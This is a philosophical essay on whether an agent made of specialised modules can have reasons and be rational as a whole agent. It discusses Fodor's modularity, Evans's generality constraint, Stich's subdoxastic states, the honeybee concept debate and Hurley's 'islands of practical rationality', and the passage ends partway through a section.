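# Can a system built from specialised modules have reasons as a whole agent?

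## What does it mean for a whole agent, and not one of its parts, to have a reason?

Many theories in psychology and artificial intelligence describe a mind as a collection of modules, which are distinguishable processing systems that each have their own task. Philosophers of action instead explain what an agent does by its reasons. For example, she took the umbrella because it was going to rain. It is not obvious how the two descriptions fit together. If separate modules do all the processing, does the agent they make up have reasons, and can it be rational, or do its parts merely process information? This question is discussed in the philosophy of animal minds, the study of cognitive architecture and the philosophy of action, where the same words often mean different things.

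A small foraging animal might have three modules. The food module registers the smell and look of seeds and steers the animal towards them. The shelter module tracks the nearest burrow and steers the animal home when the weather worsens. The predator module registers dark shapes overhead and makes the animal dash for cover. While the animal is feeding in the open, a hawk's shadow crosses the grass, and the animal runs under a thorn bush. The hawk is an excellent reason to run, but whose reason is it? One could say that it is the animal's, or that only the predator module registered the hawk and talk of the animal's reason is a loose way of describing what that module did.

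The animal is invented, but theorists have proposed similar minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists think natural selection would have produced separate modules for recurrent problems such as finding food and finding shelter. In artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985) described a mind made of simple specialists. As Bryson summarises the model in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience*, an agency for play competes with an agency for eating, and once play has control, the agencies for blocks and for dolls compete in turn.

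### Reasons that explain, favour and motivate

The question is hard partly because "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three of them using the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and Othello has none for the killing. A *motivating* reason is the consideration in the light of which someone acts, and Othello's is Desdemona's supposed infidelity. The *explanatory* reason for the killing is that he believes she was unfaithful. This differs from his motivating reason because he deliberates about what Desdemona has done, and hardly at all about his own beliefs.

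Suppose the shadow on the grass comes from a falling leaf instead of a hawk, and the animal still runs. There is an explanatory reason, because the predator module responded to a dark shape, but no normative reason, because there is nothing to run from. Whether the animal has a motivating reason is contested. It would be contested even if a hawk had cast the shadow, because a fact can favour an action without being what the agent acts on. For example, a finance minister might introduce a sugar tax that will reduce child obesity, but do it only because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

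The question is whether the forager has a reason of its own, meaning a consideration that favours the action from the point of view of the whole agent and for which the agent acts. Philosophers dispute what it takes for a consideration to favour an action from an agent's point of view. Many hold that anyone who acts for a reason sees something good in the action. Warren Quinn imagined a man who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing good in having them on. The man does not seem to be acting for a reason. A predator module might give the forager only a similar disposition to react to shadows. Critics reply that animals and young children might act for reasons while lacking the concepts to represent their actions as good.

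Most philosophers now hold that a motivating reason is the consideration acted on, not the mental state of believing it. A consideration such as *that a hawk is overhead* has no location in an animal's head. A state that carries this information does have a location, but finding that state in the predator module doesn't show whether the animal acted for the reason.

### Doing what is reasonable and finding it reasonable

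An animal can do the reasonable thing without any view about reasons. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. For example, people who see the last bus about to leave might run to reach the door in time, or so that the driver will see them and wait. Often they could not say which, because all they felt was dismay at the thought of missing the bus. There may still have been a particular reason without which they would not have run.

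Butterfill bases this contrast on a dispute about what makes something an agent's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates any gift of flowers. Either fact would justify the purchase, so what makes one of them, and not the other, Ashwin's reason? A "Mentalist", in Butterfill's terms, answers that the contents of Ashwin's state of mind do. A "Teleologist" appeals to the function of the action. In a simplified form of Ruth Millikan's version, earlier purchases of this kind succeeded because the recipients liked lilies, and that history explains why Ashwin buys them now. Sarah's liking lilies is his reason because it is a condition for the action to succeed in the normal way. Mentalists and Teleologists can agree in every case about what the reason was, but they disagree about what makes it the reason. Butterfill proposes that each correctly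 describes a different kind of action.

The Teleologist's model fits the forager well, because the dash has the function of getting the animal to safety and normally succeeds only where there is a predator to escape. The hawk is therefore a reason for the dash. But this does not make the forager a mere mechanism that we describe as having a reason. Butterfill, following a standard view, takes behaviour to be purposive when an agent has a goal that could lead to any of a range of actions and normally leads to the most appropriate one. If the forager would dash for the same bush even with the hawk perched in it, the purpose begins to look like one we have read into its behaviour.

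The Mentalist's model requires more, as the case of Richard shows. Richard favours a subordinate because he believes that she is very wealthy and he wants her good opinion. He also believes that favouritism never impresses the wealthy, but he cannot help himself. The belief about her wealth is Richard's own and causes his action, but her wealth is not his reason, because he does not think it counts in favour of the action. If a belief of the whole person can cause an action without supplying the person's reason, then a state inside a module cannot supply that reason merely by causing the action.

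Butterfill reserves the phrase "done for reasons" for agents who are aware of their reasons as reasons, and he thinks that rats, dogs and infants respond to reasons but never knowingly. The forager fails that standard, but so would an animal with a single undivided mind, so the failure would have nothing to do with modules. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley sets a lower standard, arguing that an animal can act for reasons of its own without being conscious of them. Its perceptions and aims must together make the action appropriate from its perspective, with room for mistakes. The reason must also cause the action in the right way, so that the animal acts for the reason and not merely in agreement with it. The number and separateness of an agent's modules might affect whether it meets this lower standard.

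### Three ways of being rational

"Rational" is about as ambiguous as "reason". In one sense, behaviour is rational if it reliably serves the agent's goals or, in an evolved creature, survival and reproduction. An agent can succeed in this sense while getting things wrong. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, a 2006 defence of modular theories of mind, note that information-processing systems evolved because of their effects on fitness, which only sometimes depend on true belief. A predator-detection module that responds to every passing leaf would be wrong most of the time but might still keep an animal alive longer than a more discriminating one.

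Philosophers more often mean one of two other things, which *Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) calls structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality is consistency among an agent's attitudes. Someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike is structurally irrational, and we can tell this without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing. Substantive rationality is responsiveness to reasons. Staking your life savings on a horse race is irrational in this sense, even if your attitudes are consistent.

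Philosophers disagree about how coherence and responsiveness to reasons are related. John Broome and others use "rationality" only for coherence. Most epistemologists also count a failure to respond to one's evidence as irrational. Some writers try to reduce coherence to responsiveness. A modular agent raises a separate difficulty for each conception, however the word is used.

Coherence is a relation among the attitudes of a single agent. If one neighbour believes the shop is open and another believes it is shut, neither is irrational. So when the food module's output favours staying and the predator module's output favours running, the forager is incoherent only if both outputs amount to attitudes of the forager. If they do not, the forager is no more inconsistent than the two neighbours are, but this does not show that it is rational.

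In an example of Broome's, Lois eats fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she has no idea it is there and is not irrational for eating. Defenders of substantive rationality therefore often say that rationality requires an agent to respond only to the reasons its evidence makes available. When a single module holds the relevant information and no other system can use it, it is unclear whether the information is available to the whole animal, or whether the animal is in roughly the same position as Lois.

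### What counts as a module

So far "module" has meant only a processing system with its own task. The philosopher Jerry Fodor meant a good deal more by it in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the book that began the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his nine marks in their original order:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals only with a restricted class of information or problems.
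2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it going whether or not the agent likes it, so that English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: consciousness has access to its results but not to the intermediate steps.
4. Fast processing, which for Fodor means about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while working, the system cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
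6. "Shallow" outputs, which are cheap to compute and not very specific (*dog*, say, but not *proton*).
7. Fixed neural architecture.
8. Characteristic patterns of breakdown, as when brain damage destroys the recognition of faces and spares most other abilities.
9. A characteristic pace and sequence of development.

For Fodor, a system is modular if it has most of the nine features "to some interesting extent", and encapsulation matters most. He confined modules to systems such as those for perception and language, because almost anything a thinker knows may bear on what the thinker should believe next, and an encapsulated system cannot draw freely on that knowledge.

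Barrett and Kurzban define a module as a functionally specialised mechanism shaped by natural selection, rather than by the checklist. Whether a given module is automatic or encapsulated is an empirical question for each case. They compare modules to bodily organs: the skin, the liver and the eye all do specialised work, but no list of design features covers all three. Peter Carruthers, the most thorough defender of *massive modularity*, the thesis that the mind is modular throughout or nearly so, also gives up encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense. Much of the dispute over massive modularity therefore arises because the two sides mean different things by "module". A mind could be entirely modular by Barrett and Kurzban's definition and contain almost no modules of Fodor's kind.

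Writers often treat domain specificity and encapsulation as the same thing, but the difference matters for the forager. The Müller-Lyer illusion helps to show it. Two horizontal lines of the same length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads that point in towards the line and the other in arrowheads that point away from it. A viewer who measures the lines and is convinced that they are equal still sees them as unequal. The visual system is encapsulated in that it does not use the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal.

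Domain specificity concerns the range of things a system can work on, and the illusion does not show how wide that range is for the visual system. In principle, a system can be domain-specific without being encapsulated, or the reverse. A food-choice system might do nothing but select what to eat, yet draw on everything the animal remembers about past illness, the season and the habits of its rivals. It would be domain-specific but not encapsulated. A device that took any two premises on any subject and drew the conclusion that followed, using no other information, would be encapsulated but not domain-specific. Barrett and Kurzban compare a system to a pipe, where domain specificity concerns what can enter and encapsulation concerns whether anything outside can affect the flow further along. They add that the distinction blurs for systems less like pipes, where any influence on the processing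 could count as another input.

Susceptibility to the illusion varies with age and culture more than textbooks suggest, and adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari are nearly immune. This suggests that visual experience during childhood shapes the system. It does not show that adults who know about the illusion can stop seeing it at will, so the example still works here.

### The agent and the mechanisms inside it

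In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Daniel Dennett introduced the usual vocabulary for separating what a person does from what goes on inside them. He contrasted the level at which we explain people by their sensations, needs, beliefs and intentions with "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the contrast with a classic model of working memory. At the personal level, a person follows a set of directions, while at the subpersonal level one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates them.

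Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, argues that the personal/subpersonal distinction is more than a distinction between a whole and its parts. A mass of gas is a whole with molecules for parts, and kinetic theory uses the molecules to explain what the gas laws also explain about the mass, but nobody explains the behaviour of the gas or its molecules by reasons. Explaining a person's action by reasons shows that it was an understandable thing to do, and on Hornsby's reading of the early Dennett, no account of the nervous system can show that. Many philosophers of cognitive science are less strict. Zoe Drayson's *Uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012) treats the two levels as two types of psychological explanation, "horizontal" and "vertical". Roughly, a horizontal explanation cites the earlier states that led to an event, and a vertical explanation cites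 the components that make a capacity possible. The disagreement continues, and *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) still describes the distinction as surrounded by confusion.

Much of the argument has been about whether psychological terms that apply to a person can also apply to the person's parts. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker (2003) accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole, such as saying that a brain area decides or believes. Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that this likeness justifies extending the words to them.

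The forager case requires the opposite step, from part to whole, and that step also needs a defence. The early visual system computes depth from the small disparity between the images on the two retinas. When a woman reaches for a cup because it is close to her, the disparity helps explain how she can see that it is close, but it is not among her reasons for reaching, and she may never have heard of it. So even if Dennett is right, and the predator module contains something that deserves to be called a reason, we need a further argument to show that the reason is the animal's.

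One could argue that a belief belongs to the whole person because it is integrated, meaning that it guides what the person does. For example, someone who believes that oranges are not green will pass over the oranges when asked for green fruit. Consciousness is a poorer criterion because, as the Open Encyclopedia points out, we credit people with that belief even if they have never had the thought. How much integration is enough, and whether reflexes count, remains open. A state that is in a part of the person may also belong to the whole person. Hurley allows that in self-deception a person may divide into subsystems, some of them unconscious, that still belong to the personal level, because the need to keep attitudes consistent drives the division.

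Dennett and Hornsby had persons in mind, and the forager is not a person. Hornsby grants that there could be an animal and a "sub-animal" level, but thinks the distinction would have a different point so long as we do not explain animals by their beliefs and intentions. Hurley thinks we often can explain them that way, if only patchily. De Pinedo and Noble (2008), in *Beyond persons*, extend the distinction to any agent, rational or not, biological or artificial. They contrast explanations of how an agent interacts with its environment with explanations of the physical or computational conditions that make the interaction possible. "Agent level" and "subagent level" are neutral names for the two levels. The dispute over the forager is about whether the hawk belongs in an explanation at the agent level, as something the animal acted on, or only in one at the subagent level.

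### Two arguments against reasons of the whole

Two lines of thought lead from a modular architecture to the conclusion that the whole agent has no reasons. Each combines premises from writers with different purposes. Some of these writers reject the conclusion, and others were not thinking about modules.

The *argument from generality* starts from the view, which Hurley describes in order to oppose, that having reasons requires conceptual abilities and *inferential promiscuity*. A piece of information is inferentially promiscuous if it can combine with any other in inference. Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a well-known requirement of this kind on thought. It holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". The other half of the argument comes from Fodor's account of modules.

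1. An agent has a reason of its own only if it can use the relevant information generally, and not just on the kind of problem for which it acquired the information.
2. An agent can use information generally only if it can combine that information with whatever else it knows.
3. A domain-specific, encapsulated module cannot combine its information with information held elsewhere in the agent.
4. An agent that consists entirely of such modules has no other system that could do the combining.
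5. Therefore an agent that consists entirely of such modules has no reasons of its own.

The *argument from conflict* starts instead from the premise that a reason must favour an action from the agent's point of view. It adds a view like Minsky's, in which specialised systems compete for control of one body.

1. A consideration is an agent's own reason only if it favours the action from the point of view of the whole agent.
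2. A whole agent has a point of view on what to do only if it brings its aims and its information to bear on that question together.
3. In a modular agent, each module produces an output that reflects only its own task and its own information.
4. When these outputs conflict, one of them gains control of the body without the agent's bringing its aims and information together.
5. Therefore a modular agent whose modules conflict has no single point of view on what to do.
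6. Therefore the consideration behind the winning output is not the agent's own reason.

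## Must an agent be able to use what it knows outside one domain?

The most detailed work on the argument from generality concerns concepts, the components of thoughts. Put in terms of concepts, the argument runs:

1. An agent has a reason of its own only if it has the concepts needed to grasp that reason.
2. Concepts recombine freely. Anyone who has them can put them together in new thoughts, whatever they are concepts of.
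3. In a wholly modular mind, representations do not recombine freely, because each module keeps its own stock of them.
4. Therefore a wholly modular mind contains no concepts, and an agent with such a mind has no reasons of its own.

No one author defends the whole argument. The premise about recombination comes from Gareth Evans, who was writing about human thought in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a year before Fodor's book on modules. Weiskopf's *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) and Aguilera Dreyse's *Do honeybees have concepts?* (2011) argue that certain modular minds fail Evans's constraint, but their conclusion is about concepts, not reasons. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), Carruthers argues that bees and other invertebrates do have concepts, using a weaker version of the constraint. The premise that reasons require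 concepts is part of the view of reasons that Hurley opposes.

### What Evans's constraint requires

Evans held that thinking involves exercising separable abilities. To think that the hawk is overhead, someone must be able to think of the hawk and must understand what it is to be overhead. If these are two abilities, each can be exercised without the other. Someone who can also think about the thorn bush can therefore think that the thorn bush is overhead, though they need not believe it or have any use for it. A creature that could think of the hawk only as overhead, and of being overhead only as something that hawks do, would have only one ability.

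It is hard to say how demanding Evans's generality constraint is. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, argue that Evans left open what it is to be *able* to have a thought, what it is to *entertain* one, and how many of the possible recombinations a thinker has to manage. If entertaining a thought means knowing what would make it true, normal adults fail the constraint. Most people know roughly what would make it true that Obama passed the health care bill, but hardly anyone knows what would make it true that the health care bill passed Obama. If recognising a well-formed combination is enough, adults meet the constraint, but meeting it shows little about them.

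Evans seems to have exempted combinations that mix categories, such as *Caesar is prime*, and he conceded that the constraint might be an ideal to which human thought "only approximately conforms". *The generality of particular thought* also rejects a strong version of the constraint and argues for a weaker one.

There is a good reason to want some such requirement, even if its exact form is unclear. Weiskopf, in *The architecture of higher thought*, gives the example of someone who knows that Sophie is a cat and that the building prohibits cats. The first is a biological classification and the second is a social rule, and the thinker has to combine them in one inference to conclude that the building prohibits Sophie. If biology and social rules occupied separate, unconnected modules, the thinker could have both pieces of information indefinitely and never reach the conclusion. Recombination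 is not sufficient, since the thinker also needs a rule of inference that leads from the premises to the conclusion, but the thinker can't apply that rule without combining the premises.

The prohibition on cats is a reason to leave Sophie at home, but it could hardly be *someone's* reason for doing so if they could not connect the rule with Sophie. The forager might be in that position. Its food module registers that there are plenty of seeds under the far bush, and its predator module registers that a hawk often perches there. An animal that could combine these two facts would have a reason to feed elsewhere before any hawk came into view.

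### Information that is cut off from belief

A person can also have information that never interacts with the rest of what they know. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described such cases without relying on the notion of a concept. *Subdoxastic states* help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. Competent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, but they usually cannot explain how. Stich supposes, for the sake of the example, that their language systems store rules of grammar and use them to produce these judgments.

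Suppose your language system stores a certain rule, and you come to believe that if this is a rule of your language, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who *believes* that it is a rule probably will. The stored rule and the linguist's belief carry the same information, but the stored rule leads only to judgements about sentences, while the belief can combine with almost anything else the linguist believes. Stich therefore calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous".

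Beliefs are normally open to consciousness as well as to inference, and Stich uses an experiment by E. H. Hess to separate the two features. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so the information was not inaccessible to consciousness in the way that rules of grammar are. But until they noticed, it was inferentially isolated. If the earlobes had also been enlarged and a man had noticed only that, he would not have concluded that several features of the face had changed. Stich thinks this isolation, rather than inaccessibility to consciousness, makes us reluctant to call the state a belief.

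Stich's distinction does not let us classify all the forager's states as subdoxastic. The states he describes are isolated from a large body of connected beliefs that the same person has, and a wholly modular animal has no such body of beliefs. Subdoxastic states are also, by definition, among the causes of beliefs, so an animal without beliefs could not have them. Stich was explaining how we sort the states of human adults, and he treats isolation as a matter of degree. His account makes clear what it is for information to be in a person without being at the person's disposal, but it does not settle whether an animal in which *all* the information is compartmentalised has any of it at its disposal.

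### Weiskopf's case against modular minds

Weiskopf criticises massive modularity as a claim about human minds and examines two defences of it. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, asks how a massively modular mind could be flexible and sensitive to context. Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, describes a mind that is largely, but "by no means wholly", modular, in which the language faculty combines the outputs of modules that deal with different subjects. Weiskopf concludes that neither defence explains generality "within the confines of a genuinely modular architecture".

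We can reconstruct the difficulty as a dilemma. Either a modular mind lacks generality, or it gets its generality from a part that is not a module. To draw the conclusion about Sophie, the mind could have a module that combines biological classifications with social rules. But people also combine biology with arithmetic, and social rules with geography. A mind with twenty domains has 190 pairs of domains and 1,140 triples, and it is implausible that each has its own module. The alternative is a single system that accepts contents from every domain. This would provide generality, but the system would not be domain-specific, and if it could consult everything the person knows, it would not be encapsulated either.

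How much this proves depends on what counts as a module. By Barrett and Kurzban's definition, the language faculty's distinctive evolved job is enough to make it a module, even though the sentences it produces can be about anything. A critic who thinks modules must have a restricted subject matter will reply that Carruthers has brought in a general-purpose system under another name. Carruthers and the critic could agree about how the mind works and still disagree about whether it is "genuinely modular". Their agreement matters more for the question about reasons, because what we call the mechanism that combines an agent's information doesn't affect whether the agent can have reasons.

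Which mechanism combines information from different modules is an empirical dispute. Rice (2011), in *Massive Modularity, Content Integration, and Language*, argues that the evidence Carruthers relies on does not show that the language faculty does the combining, and that it probably happens outside that faculty. If language is what joins the modules, then bees and other foraging animals have no means of joining theirs, but if something else joins them in people, some animals might have it too.

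Weiskopf takes a less sweeping position in the later *The architecture of higher thought*, where he treats free recombination as one of three marks of conceptual thought. All three come in degrees, so a creature may be a marginal case. He also insists that the constraint does not rule out modular minds by definition, and that one has to examine a given architecture to find out whether it achieves generality. Even in the 2010 paper, Weiskopf grants that a massively modular mind could be very flexible in behaviour and cognition, though he denies that it could have conceptual thought of the human kind.

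### The honeybee with two kinds of thought about its hive

Aguilera Dreyse applies the constraint to a simple animal, the honeybee. Honeybees seem to navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. Carruthers thinks they have a separate module for each task, and that they have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse grants, for the sake of argument, that thinking is computation with language-like symbols and that minds may be massively modular, then asks whether an animal that fits both descriptions must have concepts.

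Suppose the outdoor module can represent the hive and the colour blue, and the indoor module can represent the hive and the odour of wax. When the bee is outside, it can think that the hive is blue, and when it is inside, it can think that the hive smells of wax. No part of the bee combines the two, so the bee can never think that the hive is both blue and smells of wax.

Aguilera Dreyse's first argument concerns whether the bee has the concept HIVE. On the theory of thought he uses, three things determine which concept a symbol expresses: what it is about, the form in which it presents its object, and the inferences it enters into. *Water* and *H2O* are about the same stuff, but the first may lead someone to think of drinking and the second to think of chemistry. The bee's two symbols are both about the hive, but they differ in format and lead to entirely different inferences.

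Carruthers accepts this and suggests that the bee has several languages of thought, one for each module. Aguilera Dreyse thinks this makes concepts too easy to have. A thinker's different ways of reasoning about hives must cohere to some degree. Otherwise, having the concept HIVE amounts to little more than responding to hives in various ways, much as a trained pigeon can sort pictures of trees by their visual features without knowing what a tree is. In people, language may connect the different ways of thinking by providing a common medium, which bees lack.

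This argument seems to establish less than he wants. If someone learned about water at home and about H2O from a textbook, but never found out that they are the same, we would say that this person had two concepts of one substance, not that they had none. The bee might likewise have one concept of the hive that it uses in flight and another that it uses inside the hive. To rule this out, one would have to show that no module, considered by itself, contains a concept.

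The second argument goes further towards this. Aguilera Dreyse imagines a bee whose flower-recognition module represents green, yellow and red, but not the hive. Its outdoor navigation module represents the hive, green and yellow, but not red. The bee could think that the hive is green and that it is yellow, but not that it is red, even though its flower-recognition module represents red. It therefore seems to violate Evans's constraint.

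The thoughts the bee *can* have also pose a problem. For Evans, recombination requires a thinker to exercise the same ability in each thought. The bee can think in one module that the flower is yellow and in the other that the hive is yellow. But according to Aguilera Dreyse, modules are like bodily organs, and different organs have different capacities. The bee would then have two abilities that happen to concern the same colour.

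The comparison with organs is not decisive, because organs with different jobs can still share a good deal, as the heart and lungs share blood. The flower module and the navigation module could both get their information about colour from one visual system, in which case a single ability to recognise yellow would underlie both thoughts. We would need evidence about bees to know whether their modules share anything in this way, because it can't be inferred from the general idea of a module.

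Clapp and Duhau object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that such a bee violates the constraint. In an example of Carruthers's that they discuss, a bee can think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive and that the brood chamber is above it, but perhaps cannot think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Carruthers agrees that the bee would then fail the constraint in its strong form. Clapp and Duhau reply that the constraint covers only grammatical combinations, and that which combinations are grammatical depends on the system of representation. If the bee uses one system indoors and another outdoors, the mixed thought is grammatical in neither, so the bee doesn't violate the constraint by failing to have it, just as a person doesn't violate it by failing to think a string of words in an impossible order.

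If this is right, the bee may have concepts. But a bee that satisfied the constraint separately in each of its two systems still could not use the position of the brood chamber to decide where to search for nectar. Someone who believes that reasons require inferential promiscuity can therefore grant that the bee has concepts and still deny that it has reasons.

Aguilera Dreyse leaves open the possibility that some modular minds could have thoughts. He says that more sophisticated architectures, with large conceptual networks or mechanisms for cognitive integration, may escape both of his arguments. One possible mechanism for integration is *metarepresentation*, the capacity to represent one's own representations, which might combine contents from different modules. Some authors think only a few animals, such as certain primates, have this capacity, while others think it is widespread.

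The concession limits the third premise of the argument from generality to minds in which nothing connects the modules. It doesn't follow from a mind's consisting of modules that nothing connects them, because a connecting mechanism might itself be a specialised module.

### How much recombination is enough?

Carruthers himself responds by requiring less recombination. Suppose a creature can think *Fa*, that a thing *a* has a property *F*. The strong version of his constraint requires that it could also think *Ga* and *Fb* for *all* other concepts *G* and *b* that it could have. The weak version requires this only for *some* other concepts *G* and *b*. Aguilera Dreyse's bee, which can think that the hive is green and that the hive is yellow, meets the weak constraint even though it can never think that the hive is red.

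For Carruthers, the important thing is that thoughts have parts that can appear in other thoughts. Being able to form every combination is an ideal that perhaps only humans come near. Carruthers still thinks that some apparent concepts may not be concepts, because they are not building blocks of thought. For example, the female Australian digger wasp builds a tower over the hole where she lays her eggs. She measures it with her own body, and when it is three body lengths high she begins a bell-shaped top. She behaves as if she had the concept *three body lengths*, but if the measurement only triggers the next stage of building, it is not a component of any thought.

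Satisfying the weak constraint does not show that an agent can use its information outside one domain, whatever the constraint's merits as a test for concepts. Suppose a creature has ten concepts of things and ten concepts of properties. The strong constraint requires it to be capable of all 100 combinations. Even if we apply the weak constraint strictly, counting only concepts that the creature already has, twenty combinations are enough. They could form five groups of four, each using two concepts of things and two of properties, with no thought combining concepts from different groups. So an animal with five completely separate modules could satisfy the weak constraint.

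Aguilera Dreyse objects that the ability to recombine symbols is too weak a test even for concepts. He imagines a module with a few combinable symbols and a fixed, innate set of procedures for using them. It would pass the test, but its symbols could never take on new roles, as he thinks a genuine concept must be able to do. A lighting controller that can register *kitchen dark*, *kitchen lit*, *hall dark* and *hall lit* gives some support to this objection. Its symbols recombine, but few people would say it has the concept of a kitchen.

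Carruthers can answer the lighting controller example because he requires more than recombination. He also expects a thinker to have states that function as beliefs and desires, and to select its actions by combining them in simple practical reasoning. The controller has nothing like a desire. The objection about fixed roles is harder to answer, but it is also harder to state. A symbol that occurs in both *the hive is green* and *the hive is yellow* already appears in more than one thought. Aguilera Dreyse must mean that the symbol should be able to serve new *purposes*, but he does not say how many would be enough.

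Elisabeth Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) adds a different kind of condition, that a thinker must be able to recombine many of its representations without direct stimulation. Clapp and Duhau take her to be proposing that a creature is able to think a thought only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. Weiskopf has a similar requirement, called causal autonomy. For example, we can think about a pie when there is no pie in the room, and we can plan in summer where to find food in winter. Weiskopf also requires that when an object is present, the thinker can think about it in ways that its appearance does not dictate.

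On Camp's condition, the honeybee's problem seems to be that its thoughts depend on current input. It can think that the hive is blue only while it is outside, and that the hive smells of wax only while it is inside, because each module starts up when the relevant input arrives. Merging the two modules would not by itself fix this, since a bee with an undivided mind could still be unable to think about the hive unless something triggered the thought. The forager's shelter module, by contrast, might let it plan a route to a burrow that is out of sight, even though no other module could use the plan. Camp's condition therefore does not separate modular minds from non-modular ones.

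The ability to use knowledge outside one domain does seem intuitively connected with having reasons. If an animal can represent its burrow only while the burrow is in view, it is hard to see how it could aim at safety there from across the field. But we should not require that each thought behind an action arise spontaneously. A person who jumps away from a falling branch acts on a thought that the branch has just caused. If Camp is right, she differs from a creature of mere reflexes because she can also think about branches when none is falling.

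### From missing concepts to missing reasons

Even if the critics are right that a creature with only separate modules has no concepts, it may still have reasons. Concluding that it has none also requires the argument's first premise, that an agent can have a reason only if it has the concepts needed to grasp that reason. Weiskopf and Aguilera Dreyse do not directly defend this premise, and it cannot be taken for granted, since Hurley denies that reasons need concepts.

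One short defence of this requirement is that a creature without concepts has no mind. *Invertebrate Minds* describes a view of this sort, which holds that having a mind means being capable of thought, and that thought requires concepts that combine in all possible ways. An animal with no mind presumably has no reasons either. But the arguments about the honeybee do not support such a strong claim. Aguilera Dreyse expressly leaves open the possibility of minds made up of non-conceptual states, such as perceptions and emotions. If such minds exist, the forager's fear of the hawk might belong to its mind even if the forager has no concept of a hawk.

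Another defence appeals to what a motivating reason is. To act for the consideration *that a hawk is overhead*, an animal must represent that consideration in some way. On this defence, only an animal with the concepts HAWK and OVERHEAD could do so. But the words we use to describe the consideration don't by themselves show how the animal represents it.

The philosopher Richard Heck argued that perceptions fail the generality constraint while beliefs satisfy it, and inferred that the two have different kinds of content. Clapp and Duhau criticise this argument by comparing two notations for a grid of four squares. One uses ordered pairs of numbers, so <1,2> and <2,1> name different squares. The other uses a letter for the column and a number for the row, in either order, so (a,2) and (2,a) name the same square. Switching the order can change which square is named only in the first notation,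 yet both notations describe the same four squares.

A state's failure to recombine therefore does not show that it has the wrong kind of content to be about the agent's reason. The constraint does not rule out that the state in the predator module might carry the information that a hawk is overhead, even though the animal can do little with that information.

One could try to close the gap with beliefs instead of concepts. People normally act for a consideration only if they believe it, and Stich made inferential integration one of the marks of belief. If the forager's information about the hawk is isolated, it is not a belief, so perhaps the hawk is not the forager's reason. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* disputes this standard. It points out that human mental states meet conditions such as inferential integration only imperfectly, and it favours an account of belief based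 on action. On that account, a state that reliably sends the forager under cover could arguably be a belief even if it enters into very few inferences.

An account based on action needs some limit, however. Retinal disparity also helps to guide a person's reach for a cup, but nobody wants to count it among the person's beliefs or reasons. Some further relation between the information and the agent seems necessary. Inferential integration is one candidate, but there are others, and some cases require much less.

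For the hawk to count in favour of running from the forager's point of view, a plausible minimum is that the hawk's presence and the animal's other aims affect the same choice. The forager might stay a little longer, for example, if it were starving or if the bush were very close. It need not also be able to think that the seeds are overhead or that the hawk is edible. An animal could therefore meet this minimum and still fail Evans's constraint badly. A defender of the first premise would have to explain why such an animal had no reason to run.

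## Can an agent have reasons that hold only in certain situations?

Susan Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons of its own even if it can use them in only one kind of situation. She writes that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". She made the case in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and extended it in *Making sense of animals* (2006), which includes her replies to two critics.

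One of Hurley's examples is a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, but has never seen A and C together. The monkey registers that A is dominant over C and uses this sensibly in pursuing various goals. For instance, it might seek A's support in a quarrel with C. Yet when foraging, the same monkey may be unable to conclude that tree A has more fruit than tree C from the fact that tree A has more than tree B and tree B has more than tree C, although the inference has the same logical form. Natural selection could have produced the social ability without the general one if the social ability was more valuable. She claims only that such a monkey is possible. If A's rank could be this monkey's own reason for approaching A, then the argument from generality requires too much of agents.

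### Why Hurley begins with action

Hurley thinks that philosophers demand inferential promiscuity because they think first about belief. A reason to believe something works as a premise from which a conclusion follows, so anyone who has the reason arguably needs to grasp the premise and see what follows. Hurley objects that philosophers who start from belief may treat a reason for action as a reason to *believe* that one should do something, which makes it hard to understand how reasons for action can conflict. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and your neighbour needs a lift to hospital, you have a reason to go to lunch and a reason to drive to the hospital. Even if you decide to drive, the promise was still a reason to go to lunch. Conflicting evidence is different, because if one sign suggests that a shop is open and another suggests that it is shut, at least one of them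 is misleading.

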